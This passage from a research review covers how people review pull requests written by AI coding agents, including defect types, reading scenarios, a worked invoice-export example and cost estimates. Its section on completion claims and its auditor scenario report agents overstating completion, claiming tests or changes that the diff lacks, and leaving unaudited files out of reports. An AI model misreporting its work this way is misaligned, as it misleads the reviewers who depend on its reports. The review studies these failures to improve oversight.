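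*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares the types of defect in human and AI-written code. More than 56% of the problems in the human Python code concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program connect. Code from two of the three language models had many more problems with class structure. The patterns clearly differ, but they come from automated warnings about code samples, including warnings that a class has too few methods. They don't show what people or models would leave out of a change to an existing product.

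Missing code is a familiar human problem. *PROBE* (2026) classifies bugs that maintainers fixed, and ten categories of missing code account for almost a quarter of them. The largest of the ten is missing rejection of invalid input, at 9.2% of all the bugs. Others include missing escaping of output (1.6%) and missing limits on consumption (1.2%). Two items from the invoice example belong in these categories: the commas that could break the CSV file and the size limit that nobody mentioned.

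*PROBE* also lists the bugs that coding agents reported when they searched for defects. Missing limits made up only 0.5% of their findings, and failures to pass a parameter on to other code made up 0.7%, compared with 2.0% of the maintainers' fixes. These figures cover the bugs agents find, so they can't show that agents make these mistakes more often when writing code. They suggest that a second agent may not look for missing code in the same places as a maintainer.

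### Newer evidence on claims of completion

No study here repeats the AIDev comparisons with the agents of 2026, but several newer papers examine what agents report about their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies agents' false or unsupported claims. In 235 of these claims (69.3%), agents overstated the success of the task. Within that group, agents most often overstated how complete the work was (110 claims), and in 71 claims they promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle.

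In one of its cases, a database migration task required the same indexes, which speed up searches, on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes were there. A reviewer could easily see that step in the diff and assume it always ran.

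Agents' admissions of unfinished work may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of what they did while building or improving other agents. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for new code that had never run in its final form. The numbers are small and the tasks unusual, but it seems sensible for reviewers to spend more time checking claims that work is complete than admissions that it isn't.

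Asking the agent to check again may not be enough. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to check, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra network address and got an error, because the database had no column for it.

A report can also mislead without making a false claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit by GPT-5.6-terra, a much newer model than those behind AIDev. The agent opened 75 of 100 files and described the areas it had covered, but never mentioned the other 25. This was an audit, but an agent could describe a pull request in the same way. Reviewers can disprove the claim that a phantom change was made, but an omission like this gives them no sign that anything is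 missing.

### New, familiar and uncertain

The most clearly new kind of failure in these studies is the pull request from a session that failed before producing any code. Abujadallah and colleagues attribute 23 of their 306 rejections to agents that failed, became unreachable or made no commits. A person would have little reason to open such a pull request, but a reviewer can recognise one at a glance. An agent's detailed report of work or checks that never happened is harder to spot. People also exaggerate what they have done, so agents may differer more in how often they do it than in kind, but without a human baseline nobody can say how large the difference is.

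The skipped indexes, the absent database column, an unhandled input or a missing permission check would all fit easily into a classification of human mistakes. Defect classes drawn from human work are therefore still worth using, although reviewers shouldn't assume that each class is as common in agents' work as in human work. Reviewers also need a class for claims in the description that the diff doesn't support. The procedures for requirements documents had no such class.

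The evidence is weakest on related work in files that the agent never opened or changed, such as the payment page. The rejection studies rarely report what was missing, and the study of later repairs excludes changes that touch only other files. Agents might miss such files more often than people do, because they lack a colleague's knowledge of the product, or less often, because they can search a whole repository in seconds. No study here measures this, so a reviewer has no good reason to skip looking for missed files, whether the author is an agent or a person.

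## Writing reading scenarios for a diff, with a worked review

Agents leave out many of the same things that people do, but they also sometimes describe work that the diff doesn't contain. The five reading scenarios proposed below adapt the procedures from the inspection experiments to help a reviewer find both kinds of defect. Nobody has tested them with reviewers.

No well-tested alternative exists. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) notes that little is known about which strategies help people review AI-assisted code. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of agents' pull requests cover review activity, outcomes and project policies, but reveal little about how individual reviewers assess a change.

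### The parts of a scenario

Laitenberger and colleagues build each scenario from an introduction, instructions and questions. The introduction explains what one kind of user wants from the product. The instructions tell the reader which documents to use and what to extract from them, and the questions direct attention to particular aspects of the result. They write a scenario in five steps:

1. Identify the documents that contain relevant information about the product.
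2. List the people with an interest in it, such as the tester, the maintainer, the user and whoever wrote the preceding document.
3. Find out what information each person needs and where it is, by interviewing them if necessary.
4. Write the introduction and then the instructions, in enough detail to follow step by step. Have the reader mark or write down what they extract.
5. Add questions, but only those the reader can answer from what the instructions have helped them understand.

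For an agent's change, the documents are the list of obligations, the repository, the diff and the pull request's description. Reading order matters more than it did at Bosch, because a reader who has already seen the agent's solution may not notice what it lacks.

The Bosch scenarios have no explicit stopping rule and hardly need one, since the reader finishes with the last function in the module. A search for missing work has no natural endpoint, so each scenario here needs a rule for when to stop. Readers also need a way to record what they couldn't settle. *AIRA* (2026), an inspection framework for AI-generated code, has reviewers mark each check as pass, fail or unknown, and warns that "UNKNOWN does not mean safe". In its most critical checks, an unknown counts as a fail until someone has run the code. Readers can use the same marks for a list of obligations.

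### Reading as a tester

Tests designed from the code, like those at Bosch, cover only the branches that exist, so they are a poor way to find a missing permission check. The NASA testers worked from the requirements, which is the better model here.

The tester wants to know whether the change does what the requester asked. For each obligation, the tester drafts at least one test case with a starting state, an action and an expected result. All of these should be on paper before the tester opens the agent's tests, which may share the code's misunderstandings. The tester then runs each case or follows it through the code, and asks:

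1. Can I state the expected result from the obligation alone?
2. Would the result change with an empty list, a very long one or a different user?
3. Which lines of code produce the result?

The tester stops when every obligation has a test marked pass, fail or unknown. If an obligation is too vague to test, the tester sends it back to the requester.

### Reading as a user

The user wants to get a job done and has no interest in the code. The reader in this role writes the steps for using the feature and the expected result of each step, much as the NASA readers wrote a user manual. The steps come from the list of obligations and the existing product, so the reader can write them before seeing the diff. The reader then runs the change and compares the actual results with the expected ones.

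Some reviewers already run agents' work for themselves. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) wrote, "I now routinely run AI changes locally and inspect the tests myself". Writing the steps first makes it harder to accept whatever appears on the screen. The questions are:

1. How would I find this feature, and would I understand its name?
2. What do I expect to see after each step?
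3. How could I tell that the result is complete?
4. What would be different in another language or with much more data?
5. If a step fails, what do I see, and what can I do next?

The user stops after marking every step for one ordinary use, one use with a lot of data and one failure.

### Reading as a maintainer

Neither the NASA nor the Bosch experiment included the maintainer's perspective, although a University of Maryland project page lists it as a possible one. Laitenberger and colleagues name the maintainer as the main candidate for a third reader of code. They cite Votta's report that most issues found in code inspections concern maintenance and don't affect what the program does.

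For an agent's diff, the maintainer has an additional use, which is to look for files the agent should have changed but didn't. This reader lists the files and call sites (places where the code uses a particular function) that the change ought to affect. Most of the list can come from the repository before the maintainer opens the diff. After opening it, the maintainer adds the call sites of any existing function that the agent altered. The questions are:

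1. When someone last added a similar feature, which files did they change?
2. What else uses the functions or data that this change alters?
3. Does any remaining text or code refer to something the change removed?
4. For each file on my list that the agent left alone, is there a good reason?

The question about leftovers comes from a pull request that Watanabe and colleagues describe. The agent had changed the code but left an outdated section on the related optional dependencies in the installation instructions, and someone had to remove it.

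The maintainer could follow connections through the repository indefinitely, so a practical limit is one step from the change. They check the code that directly uses an altered function, and go further only if that code passes the altered result on. They stop when they have marked every entry on the list as changed, rightly unchanged or missing.

### Matching claims to the diff

The remaining two scenarios are defect-based. The first is for phantom changes, and its reader takes the standpoint of an auditor who accepts nothing in the description without evidence. The auditor copies each claim into a table and writes next to it the lines of the diff that support it. "Adds tests for filtering and permissions" becomes two claims, because one could be true and the other false. The auditor asks:

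1. Which lines carry out this claim?
2. If the claim is about something the agent did, such as running the tests, where is the record?
3. Which parts of the diff does the description leave out?

The last question has the auditor work backwards, from the changed code to the claims in the description. Gong and colleagues found that understated scope was the most common mismatch for both Cursor (52.8% of its mismatches) and Devin (41.0%). They suggest a quick check for descriptions that seem too brief for the amount of code changed. The auditor stops when every claim either has supporting lines or is marked as having none, and every changed file has a claim that accounts for it.

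Most of this work will confirm that the description is right. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared agents' descriptions with their diffs and found that the two generally match. It suggests automated checks to flag pull requests where they match unusually poorly. These checks could save time, but they might miss one false sentence among twenty true ones. If time is short, it makes sense to start with claims about tests and security, since believing a false one could lead a reviewer to skip an important check.

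### Looking for unfinished code

The other defect-based reader assumes that the agent took a shortcut somewhere and tries to find it. This reader lists every suspicious place in the diff, looking for three things:

- Placeholders, such as a comment promising later work or a function that always returns the same value.
- Skipped branches, where the code stops early or catches an error and does nothing useful with it.
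- Tests that assert little, such as one that checks only that a function ran without crashing.

Error handling deserves particular attention. Watanabe and colleagues report that agents' code frequently takes an optimistic approach to errors and doesn't distinguish failures it can recover from from those it can't. For each entry, the reader asks:

1. Does the result depend on the input, as it should?
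2. Where does this branch end, and what does the user see when it runs?
3. If I removed the code that this test is meant to check, would the test fail?

The reader can stop after examining every new branch and test. This scenario relies little on the list of obligations, but it works only where the agent has written code to examine.

### When a checklist item is enough

Porter and colleagues made their scenarios by replacing checklist items with procedures for carrying them out. One item in their checklist for missing functionality was "Are undesired events considered and their required responses specified?" A reader can answer yes after a quick look. The scenario instead requires the reader to identify every event that the system monitors for a requirement, then either find a sequence of events that would produce no output or show that none exists.

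Following a procedure takes longer than using a checklist, so procedures should be reserved for questions that a quick look can't settle. A checklist item is enough when the reader knows where to look and can recognise the answer on sight.

| What to check | Better as | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The diff is not empty | Checklist item | Visible at a glance |
| The description has no leftover template text | Checklist item | A search finds it |
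| Each language file contains the new label | Checklist item | The reader knows which files to open |
| Everyone who can reach the data has permission to see it | Scenario | The reader must first work out every route to the data |
| The tests would fail if the code were wrong | Scenario | The reader must reason through each test |

Something reviewers find by using a scenario can later become a checklist item. If maintainers keep finding untranslated labels, the project should add the language files to its checklist or have a program compare them.

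Scenarios also have a cost when their narrow focus makes readers miss other defects. Laitenberger and colleagues work out how much a pair can afford to lose. With *P*, *H* and *L* as before (the chance of finding a defect with a checklist, a targeted defect with a perspective, and any other defect with a perspective), two perspectives cover more than two checklists when

*H* − *P* > (*P* − *L*) × (1 − *P*) / (1 − *L*).

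Suppose *P* is 50% and *L* is 12%, so each reader finds 38 percentage points fewer of the defects outside their focus. The pair still benefits if each reader improves by about 22 points on the targeted defects, to 72%. A single reader whose perspective targets half the defects needs to improve on that half by more than 38 points, to over 88%, so a good checklist may be safer for someone reviewing alone.

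### Choosing perspectives by the expected errors

Basili and colleagues suggest adding readers who take the user's perspective where omissions are common. This is an example of a broader idea, that the number of readers for each perspective should depend on the mix of errors expected in the project. They left methods for doing this to future research.

A simple calculation shows how lopsided the profile must be. Suppose a maintainer has a 50% chance of finding an omission in an untouched file and a 10% chance of finding any other defect, while a tester has the opposite chances. One of each covers 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, of both kinds. Two maintainers cover 75% of the omissions in untouched files but only 19% of the other defects. If *u* is the share of defects that are omissions in untouched files, two maintainers do better only when

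0.75*u* + 0.19(1 − *u*) > 0.55,

which means that *u* must be above 64%. These chances are invented, but the example shows that a team needs more than a slight tendency towards one kind of error before it should give up a perspective.

The profile for agents is mostly unknown, particularly for untouched files. Neither the Brazilian experiments nor the one by Regnell and colleagues gave a reason to favour one perspective. One reader per perspective is a reasonable default until a project has its own counts.

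There is slightly more evidence on mismatches between descriptions and diffs. In the sample that Gong and colleagues classified by hand, phantom changes made up 53.5% of the mismatches in bug fixes and 55% in pull requests about tests. In refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), the most common mismatch was understated scope, at 40.5%. An auditor could therefore start from the description for a bug fix and from the diff for a refactoring. Because these figures are shares of known mismatches, they can help an auditor decide where to begin but not whether a full search is worthwhile.

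### Reading the CSV diff

In the invented example, an agent received the prompt "Add CSV export to the invoices page", and the reviewer and requester agreed on ten obligations. Suppose the agent's diff fulfils six of them. It leaves out the following four:

- Obligation 3, that the file includes all pages of results.
- Obligation 4, that the export checks the user's permission.
- Obligation 7, that the user sees a message if the export fails.
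- Obligation 9, that new text is available in every supported language.

The new code takes an account number from the web address, selects that account's invoices, applies the filters and writes the first 50 to a file. If something goes wrong, it records the error in the server's log and ends. The description lists tests for filtering, special characters and permissions, but the diff has none for permissions.

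The tester drafts a case with 120 matching invoices and expects 120 rows, but the code writes only 50. In another case, a customer requests a different customer's account. The tester expects a refusal, but the code produces the file. The tester then sees that the button gets its label from the project's translation system and marks the translation obligation as passed without opening the German file.

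The user runs the export in German, on an account with 120 invoices. The button's label is in English, and the file stops after 50 rows. The user never tries to open someone else's account, so the missing permission check does not affect this run.

The maintainer finds that every existing route to the invoices has an entry in a file of access rules, but that the agent didn't add one for the export. The page limit is in a file the agent changed, so it isn't on the list of untouched files. The maintainer should have caught the missing translations, but had listed the translations folder as one entry and ticked it because the agent had added the English label there. Listing each language file separately would have avoided the mistake.

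| Reader | 3. All pages | 4. Permission | 7. Failure message | 9. Translations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | 50% |
| User | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | 50% |
| Maintainer | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | 25% |

The three readers make five of 12 possible finds, a mean detection rate of 42%. Together they find three of the four omissions, a team coverage of 75%, so two of the finds are duplicates. The tester and the user would have reached the same coverage without the maintainer, although the maintainer's find also shows where the fix belongs.

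None of the three readers notices that the failure message is missing, even though it is on their list. The tester drafts the right case, finds code that catches the error, and marks the obligation as passed without checking whether a message appears on the screen. The user writes down that a message should appear but can't make the export fail, so they mark that step as unknown. When the readers compare notes, they accept the tester's pass as resolving the user's unknown. The maintainer has no reason to notice the problem because the message belongs in a file the agent changed. The team would have found the omission if it had treated the unknown as a fail until someone forced an error.

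The auditor matches claims to lines and finds tests for filtering and special characters but none for permissions. This is a fifth defect, separate from the four omissions, and none of the perspective scenarios includes a check of the description. Adding the auditor leaves coverage of the omissions at 75% but raises coverage of all five defects from 60% to 80%.

The auditor's finding also offers another way to discover the missing permission check, since someone looking for the test would naturally look for the code it should cover. This would matter most without the tester and the maintainer. A user who believed the description might have decided that permissions needed no further attention.

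Checking the description's claims against the diff doesn't reveal the missing failure message, because the description never mentions one. Searching for unfinished code probably would, because the reviewer follows the error branch to the end and asks what the user sees. The diff and its reviewers are invented, so the percentages only show how to count the defects found and are not evidence that the scenarios work.

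### When everyone works from the same wrong list

If the reviewer had misunderstood the requester and written obligation 3 as "The file contains only the 50 invoices on the screen", the tester and the user would both expect 50 rows and get them. The maintainer would still have no reason to look at the limit. If the description promised to export "the invoices shown on the page", the auditor would find lines to support it. The agent might also have written a test that the file has exactly 50 rows, which would satisfy the reader looking for weak tests.

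The team would now find only obligations 4 and 9, so its true coverage of the omissions would fall from 75% to 50%. Its own records would show 67%, or two of three known omissions. A false defect report would be just as hard to notice. If the agent had correctly exported every page, the tester and the user would both report a defect, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Every reading would also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down, such as the size limit that very large customers might need. The tester has no stated requirement to test, and the user's 120 invoices already seem like a lot. The maintainer finds no similar limit elsewhere in the project. The auditor has no claim to check, and the search for unfinished code finds nothing because no code for the limit was written.

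More readers can't solve this problem. Suppose the list contains a share *q* of the true obligations, and each of *n* readers has a chance *r* of noticing that the change fails to meet a listed one. If the readers work independently but find only omissions that are on the list, they cover

*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ].

If the list contains 80% of the obligations and each reader detects 42% of the omissions it covers, three readers find about 64% of all omissions and six find about 77%. Adding more readers cannot raise the total above 80%, because they all miss the obligations that the list leaves out. The calculations by Laitenberger and colleagues assume that inspectors find defects independently, which is not true of those obligations when readers share a list.

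The NASA pilot had a milder form of the problem, because its specifications contained inconsistencies that Basili and colleagues hadn't intended. They could compare the documents with a list of the defects they had planted, but a pull request reviewer has no such list and may not discover the mistake until someone uses the feature.

As a partial safeguard, one reader can write a separate list from the prompt and the repository before seeing the shared one. The maintainer is a good choice because much of that reader's evidence comes from the repository. The readers then ask the requester about any differences between the lists. Two people with the same prompt and code could still both miss the size limit, so at least one person who knows the customers should see the list before anyone reads the diff.

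## Deciding who reads, in what order and at what cost

The inspection experiments used two or three readers per document, and adding readers helped more than changing how they read. At NASA, three people reading in their usual way together found more defects, on average, than one person reading from an assigned perspective. A project with two more willing reviewers may therefore gain more by including them than by teaching one reviewer to read from a perspective. However, many agent-written pull requests have no visible human reader.

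### How often a person reviews an agent's change

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts the recorded reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the AIDev dataset. The pull requests all came from repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
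|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| People and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

About 84% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review or were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9% had some human participation. Reviews involving both humans and agents made up 31.1% of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests. The paper's text gives this share as 40.34%, which doesn't match its counts. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite 61.4% as the share of agents' pull requests without recorded human review, but in these data it is the share without any recorded review.

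Duma and colleagues point out that some people may have read a change and merged it without commenting. A comment doesn't prove that anyone inspected the code either. The study counts remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, and 28% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

People don't seem to avoid agents' work in particular. In repositories with both kinds of author, 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones had recorded human participation. However, people were the only reviewers in 25% of the reviewed human-written pull requests and 8% of the reviewed agent-written ones. The assumption that a pull request has several readers with distinct roles therefore fails for most pull requests in these repositories, whoever wrote them.

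Developers report reading very different amounts of code. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer writes, "I still review every line", and another, "These days I don't read much code anymore." A reading technique can help the first developer directly, but the second would first have to start reading code again or find someone else to read it.

### Do reviewers already use scenarios?

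*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. It also asked, for each kind, what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose being able to reason through all the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Another 23.8% chose tests of the risky behaviour for AI-written changes, compared with 41.0% for human-written ones.

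Reasoning through critical cases sounds much like reading as a tester, but the practitioners' answers about how they check difficult logic are more mixed.

| Method | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Simulate the code mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic | 11.1% | 20.5% |

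Rewriting part of the logic, the method closest to building a model, was nearly twice as common for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, though only a fifth of respondents chose it. Mental simulation, which the Bosch testers used with their test cases, was less common for AI-written changes. The average number of methods was about the same (3.03 for human-written changes and 2.90 for AI-written ones), so reviewers reported using different methods rather than more of them.

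This is probably closer to ad hoc reading with a stricter standard than to informal scenario reading. Reviewers have to come up with the critical cases themselves, and may do so only after seeing which ones the agent handled. There is no sign in the answers that reviewers write the cases down, take one user's standpoint or follow a stopping rule. Writing down a few cases before opening the diff would be a small change and would make missing cases easier to notice.

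The survey relies on self-reports. Respondents answered questions about both kinds of pull request in the same questionnaire, which may have encouraged them to report a difference, although they had the option of reporting none. The nearly equal human participation that Duma and colleagues found gives no sign that stricter standards bring in more reviewers, but it cannot show whether the existing reviewers read more carefully.

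### A workflow for changes to several files

Practitioners who helped to design a review tool wanted to move from the whole change to its details. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, asked 17 of them what makes agents' changes to several files hard to review. Seven returned for a second workshop and proposed a workflow with three levels:

1. **Overview.** The reviewer sees diagrams of the change and a guided tour of the agent's reasoning.
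2. **File analysis.** The tool estimates the risk of changing each file and line, treating those that people have rarely changed as riskier. A language model called the Judge marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.
3. **Code snippets.** The tool divides the change into chunks, the smallest sets of edits that work together without breaking the program or its tests. Each chunk has a link to the part of the prompt that it serves.

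Reviewers could also find omissions by following the links from the prompt to the code, because a part of the prompt with no chunk attached may be work that the agent didn't do. Otherwise, the workflow mostly organises code that the agent wrote, and the guided tour starts with the agent's own account.

The researchers designed the tool mainly to help reviewers decide which parts of a change to trust, not to find missing work. Misunderstood intent was the second most common complaint in the first workshop, after broken code, but they set both aside as problems to deal with when the agent generates the code. Perspective-based readers could still save time by using the file analysis to choose where to look more closely.

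In a later survey, 43 practitioners rated the three levels between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5, and 63% expected the tool to reduce reviewing effort. They had watched an animated demonstration but hadn't used the tool, so the survey measured expected savings. The researchers discarded another 54 responses that appeared to come from language models.

### Who takes each perspective

**Several people can take one perspective each.** The experiments tested this arrangement, and it brings in different knowledge as well as different instructions. Someone who has worked on that part of the project should do the maintainer's reading, and someone who knows the customers should do the user's. Practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* similarly suggested sending AI-written changes to the people responsible for the affected code. A small project may have only one such person.

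**One person can take the perspectives in turn.** The NASA and Bosch experiments gave each reader a single perspective, so they don't show how well this works. It saves time because the reader has to understand the change only once, but any gap in their knowledge affects every reading. They may also be tired by the third perspective, or assume that an earlier reading has already settled a question. At NASA, some readers returned to their old habits even with only one perspective to follow.

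A lone reader could reduce these problems by preparing the notes for all the perspectives before opening the diff, then checking the diff against one set of notes at a time, with a break between sets.

**Language models can read from each perspective while a person judges their findings.** *DeputyDev* (2025) describes a review assistant that divides the work similarly, with separate agents for concerns such as security, maintainability, and code communication (documentation and logging). Each agent looks for one kind of problem, so the agents resemble defect-based readers more than perspective-based ones. The maintainability agent receives the diff, the pull request's title and description, and some surrounding code. It doesn't receive the user story, a short statement of what someone needs from the software, so it can't compare the change with that need.

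Missing work is often visible only when a reader compares several documents. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) lists 11 perspectives for reviewing design documents and separates those that need only one document from those that need several. To find missing work in an agent's change, a model acting as the maintainer would need the list of obligations and access to the whole repository as well as the diff.

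*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an exploratory experiment with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, separates writing from testing more strictly. One model writes a program and the other tests it, each with its own conversation history, and the researchers try each model in both roles. The tester receives the specification and a compiled program to run, and it decides when the program is ready to submit. It keeps its tests and reruns them on each new version. This is close to the tester's scenario, because the specification is the obvious source for the expected results. But both models have the same specification, so neither can check a requirement that the specification omits.

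### When readers share their mistakes

When an AI product reviews an agent's pull request, it is often the same product that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found AI reviews on 248,641 of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, or 8.8%. At least one review came from the product that wrote the code in 208,145 of these, and at least one came from a different product in 45,269, with some pull requests having both. The study counts only reviews attributable to a known product, which may partly explain why its 8.8% share is so much lower than the 35% in the popular repositories that Duma and colleagues studied.

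Product names are only a rough guide to whether a reviewer is independent of the author, because two products can run on the same underlying model and one product can use different models for writing and reviewing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb measured who reviewed whom, how many comments reviewers made and how quickly, but not whether the comments were correct or whether author and reviewer made the same mistakes.

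A simple calculation shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose each of three readers has a 40% chance of noticing an omission. If they work independently, they cover 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If they always notice and miss the same things, they cover 40%, no more than one reader alone. Now suppose they act as a single reader for a share *c* of the omissions and independently for the rest. With a detection rate *r*, they cover

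*c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *r*)³].

If *c* is one half, coverage is 59%. With three copies of one model given different instructions, coverage could be anywhere between 40% and 78%, and a team can't work out where from the number of perspectives alone.

A team can use known omissions to estimate how often two readers miss the same ones. If each reader misses 30% and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same omission about 9% of the time. If both miss it 25% of the time, adding the second reader raises the share of omissions caught only from 70% to 75%.

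The more independent the models are, the more false alarms a person may have to judge. If three models each raise three different false alarms, someone has to judge nine. If all three raise the same ones, there are only three, but the agreement may make them look convincing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which developers accepted only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but too minor to act on. Duma and colleagues cite studies in which AI reviewers could increase the number of comments without speeding up reviews.

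The judge can also reject correct findings. If the models cover 59% of the omissions and the judge accepts nine out of ten correct reports, the final coverage is 53%. A judge who reads only the reports cannot find anything that all the models missed. The judge therefore needs the list of obligations and should read at least the riskiest parts of the change before seeing the models' findings.

The choice of test affects how useful model readers appear. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026) gives agents different personalities and emotions and compares their review comments with comments people wrote. This is a reasonable way to measure how closely the agents resemble human reviewers, but it is a poor test of whether they find omissions, because a model may get no credit for noticing something the human reviewers missed.

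### What to read first

Reviewers should read the agent's prompt before its code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed code labelled as written by a language model. Participants who treated the prompt as a requirement usually read it first, then went back and forth between it and the code. Others used the prompt as documentation to help them understand the code, and moved between the two less often. The first approach is better suited to finding omissions because it starts from what the agent should have done.

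The order of the files matters too. GitHub and similar tools list them alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) gave 106 developers a change to review that covered five files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first file contained one defect and the last contained another, and the two defects were swapped in half the conditions.

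| Defect | Found when first | Found when last | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rule ignores one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing "break" runs the wrong code | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.35 |

The paper reports that participants had 64% lower odds of finding the first defect when its file came last, though the detection rate fell by only about two-fifths. File position had no significant effect on finding the second defect. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Even so, over 70% thought position had not affected whether they found either defect.

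Developers are more worried about file order when researchers ask about it in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, 63.9% feared that it might make them miss bugs, and about two-thirds wanted to be able to change the order.

The same researchers found a much weaker pattern in project histories. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests. Later bug fixes involved 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of position from that of size. Later bug fixes are also a loose measure, since they can involve a file for reasons no reviewer could have foreseen. The study reports associations, so it cannot show that a different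 order would have prevented bugs.

If several people review a change, they can start in different places. If the figures for the discount defect applied to every file, two independent readers would have a 59% chance of finding a file's defect if both read that file last, and a 75% chance if one read it first and the other last. Readers working from different perspectives may already do this, with the tester starting from the main function and the maintainer from the access rules.

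Reordering the diff doesn't reveal files that are missing from it. The maintainer should therefore check the list of expected files first, while still fresh, and then read the changed files.

### Splitting a large change

Reviewers pay less attention to each file when a pull request is large. Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a pull request was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. If that rate held, going from five files to 15 would lower the odds by about 60%. But pull requests with around ten files, not the smallest ones, had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and the researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context.

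*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) reports that splitting a change did not help reviewers find more defects. In the experiment, 28 developers and students reviewed about 100 lines in seven files of a Java game, with three seeded defects. Half received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and the other half received them in two.

| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests | p |
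|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Median review time | 13.9 min | 12.7 min | 0.66 |

The only statistically significant improvement was in false alarms, and it was based on only seven of them. The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so the improvement could be due to chance. The code change was also small enough to review all at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about reviewing an agent's change to 40 files.

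Omissions are easier to spot when each part of the change covers one or two obligations, because an obligation with no part stands out. If the change is split by repository folder instead, the invoice export's button and its permission check could go to different reviewers, and each might assume the other had checked access. One person still has to compare all the parts with the list of obligations.

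### Estimating the minutes

The splitting experiment gives a starting point of about 14 minutes for an ordinary reading of 100 lines. At Bosch, reading from a perspective took between 10% less and 27% more time than using a checklist, so a cautious estimate adds 27%, which makes about 18 minutes. Even that may be too low, because the Bosch readers took very roughly 15 to 40 minutes per 100 lines, and the people in the splitting experiment had practised on the game's code beforehand.

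The other figures in this estimate are assumptions. Writing and confirming the list of obligations takes 15 minutes. Reading from a second or third perspective takes the same person ten minutes, and comparing notes takes each team member five. Three language models produce 12 findings, each of which takes two minutes to judge. Whoever judges them also reads the change in the ordinary way.

| Option | Calculation | Total working time |
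|---|---|---|
| One person, usual reading | 14 | 14 min |
| One person, one perspective | 15 + 18 | 33 min |
| One person, three perspectives | 15 + 18 + 10 + 10 | 53 min |
| Three people, one perspective each | 15 + 3 × (18 + 5) | 84 min |
| Three models, one judge | 15 + 14 + 12 × 2 | 53 min |

Three people working at the same time use the most working time in total, but could finish in 38 minutes. Using the models saves a person little or no time compared with taking all three perspectives alone, unless the models raise fewer findings. If eight of the 12 findings are false alarms, the person judging them spends 16 minutes on those eight. Writing the list takes up nearly half the time of reading from one perspective, so the reading takes much less time when the requester has already written a list for the prompt.

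### When the extra time is worth it

The extra time pays off if the expected saving is larger. Let *E* be the extra minutes, *p* the chance that the change lacks something important, *g* the increase in the chance of finding it, and *L* the minutes of work that follow if nobody does. The extra reading is worthwhile when

*p* × *g* × *L* > *E*.

Using one perspective adds 19 minutes to an ordinary reading. In the Brazilian experiments, perspectives raised a reader's chance of finding an omission by about five percentage points. If one change in ten lacks something important, the added reading saves time overall only when a missed omission would cause more than 3,800 minutes, or about 63 hours, of extra work. If the list and the scenario together raised the chance by 20 points, that threshold would fall to about 16 hours.

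Using three people adds 70 minutes. If they raised the chance of finding the omission by 40 percentage points, the extra time would be worthwhile when missing the omission would lose the project more than about 29 hours. Three people can therefore have a lower threshold than a single perspective that helps only slightly. These results depend heavily on *p* and *g*, which a project can estimate only by keeping records of what its reviewers miss.

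By any of these estimates, an untranslated label that takes half an hour to fix doesn't justify a scenario. A missing permission check on customers' invoices could easily take more than 63 hours to deal with, including the time to find out who saw what and tell the people affected. Changes that move money, delete data or alter access rules belong in the same group, however few lines they have.

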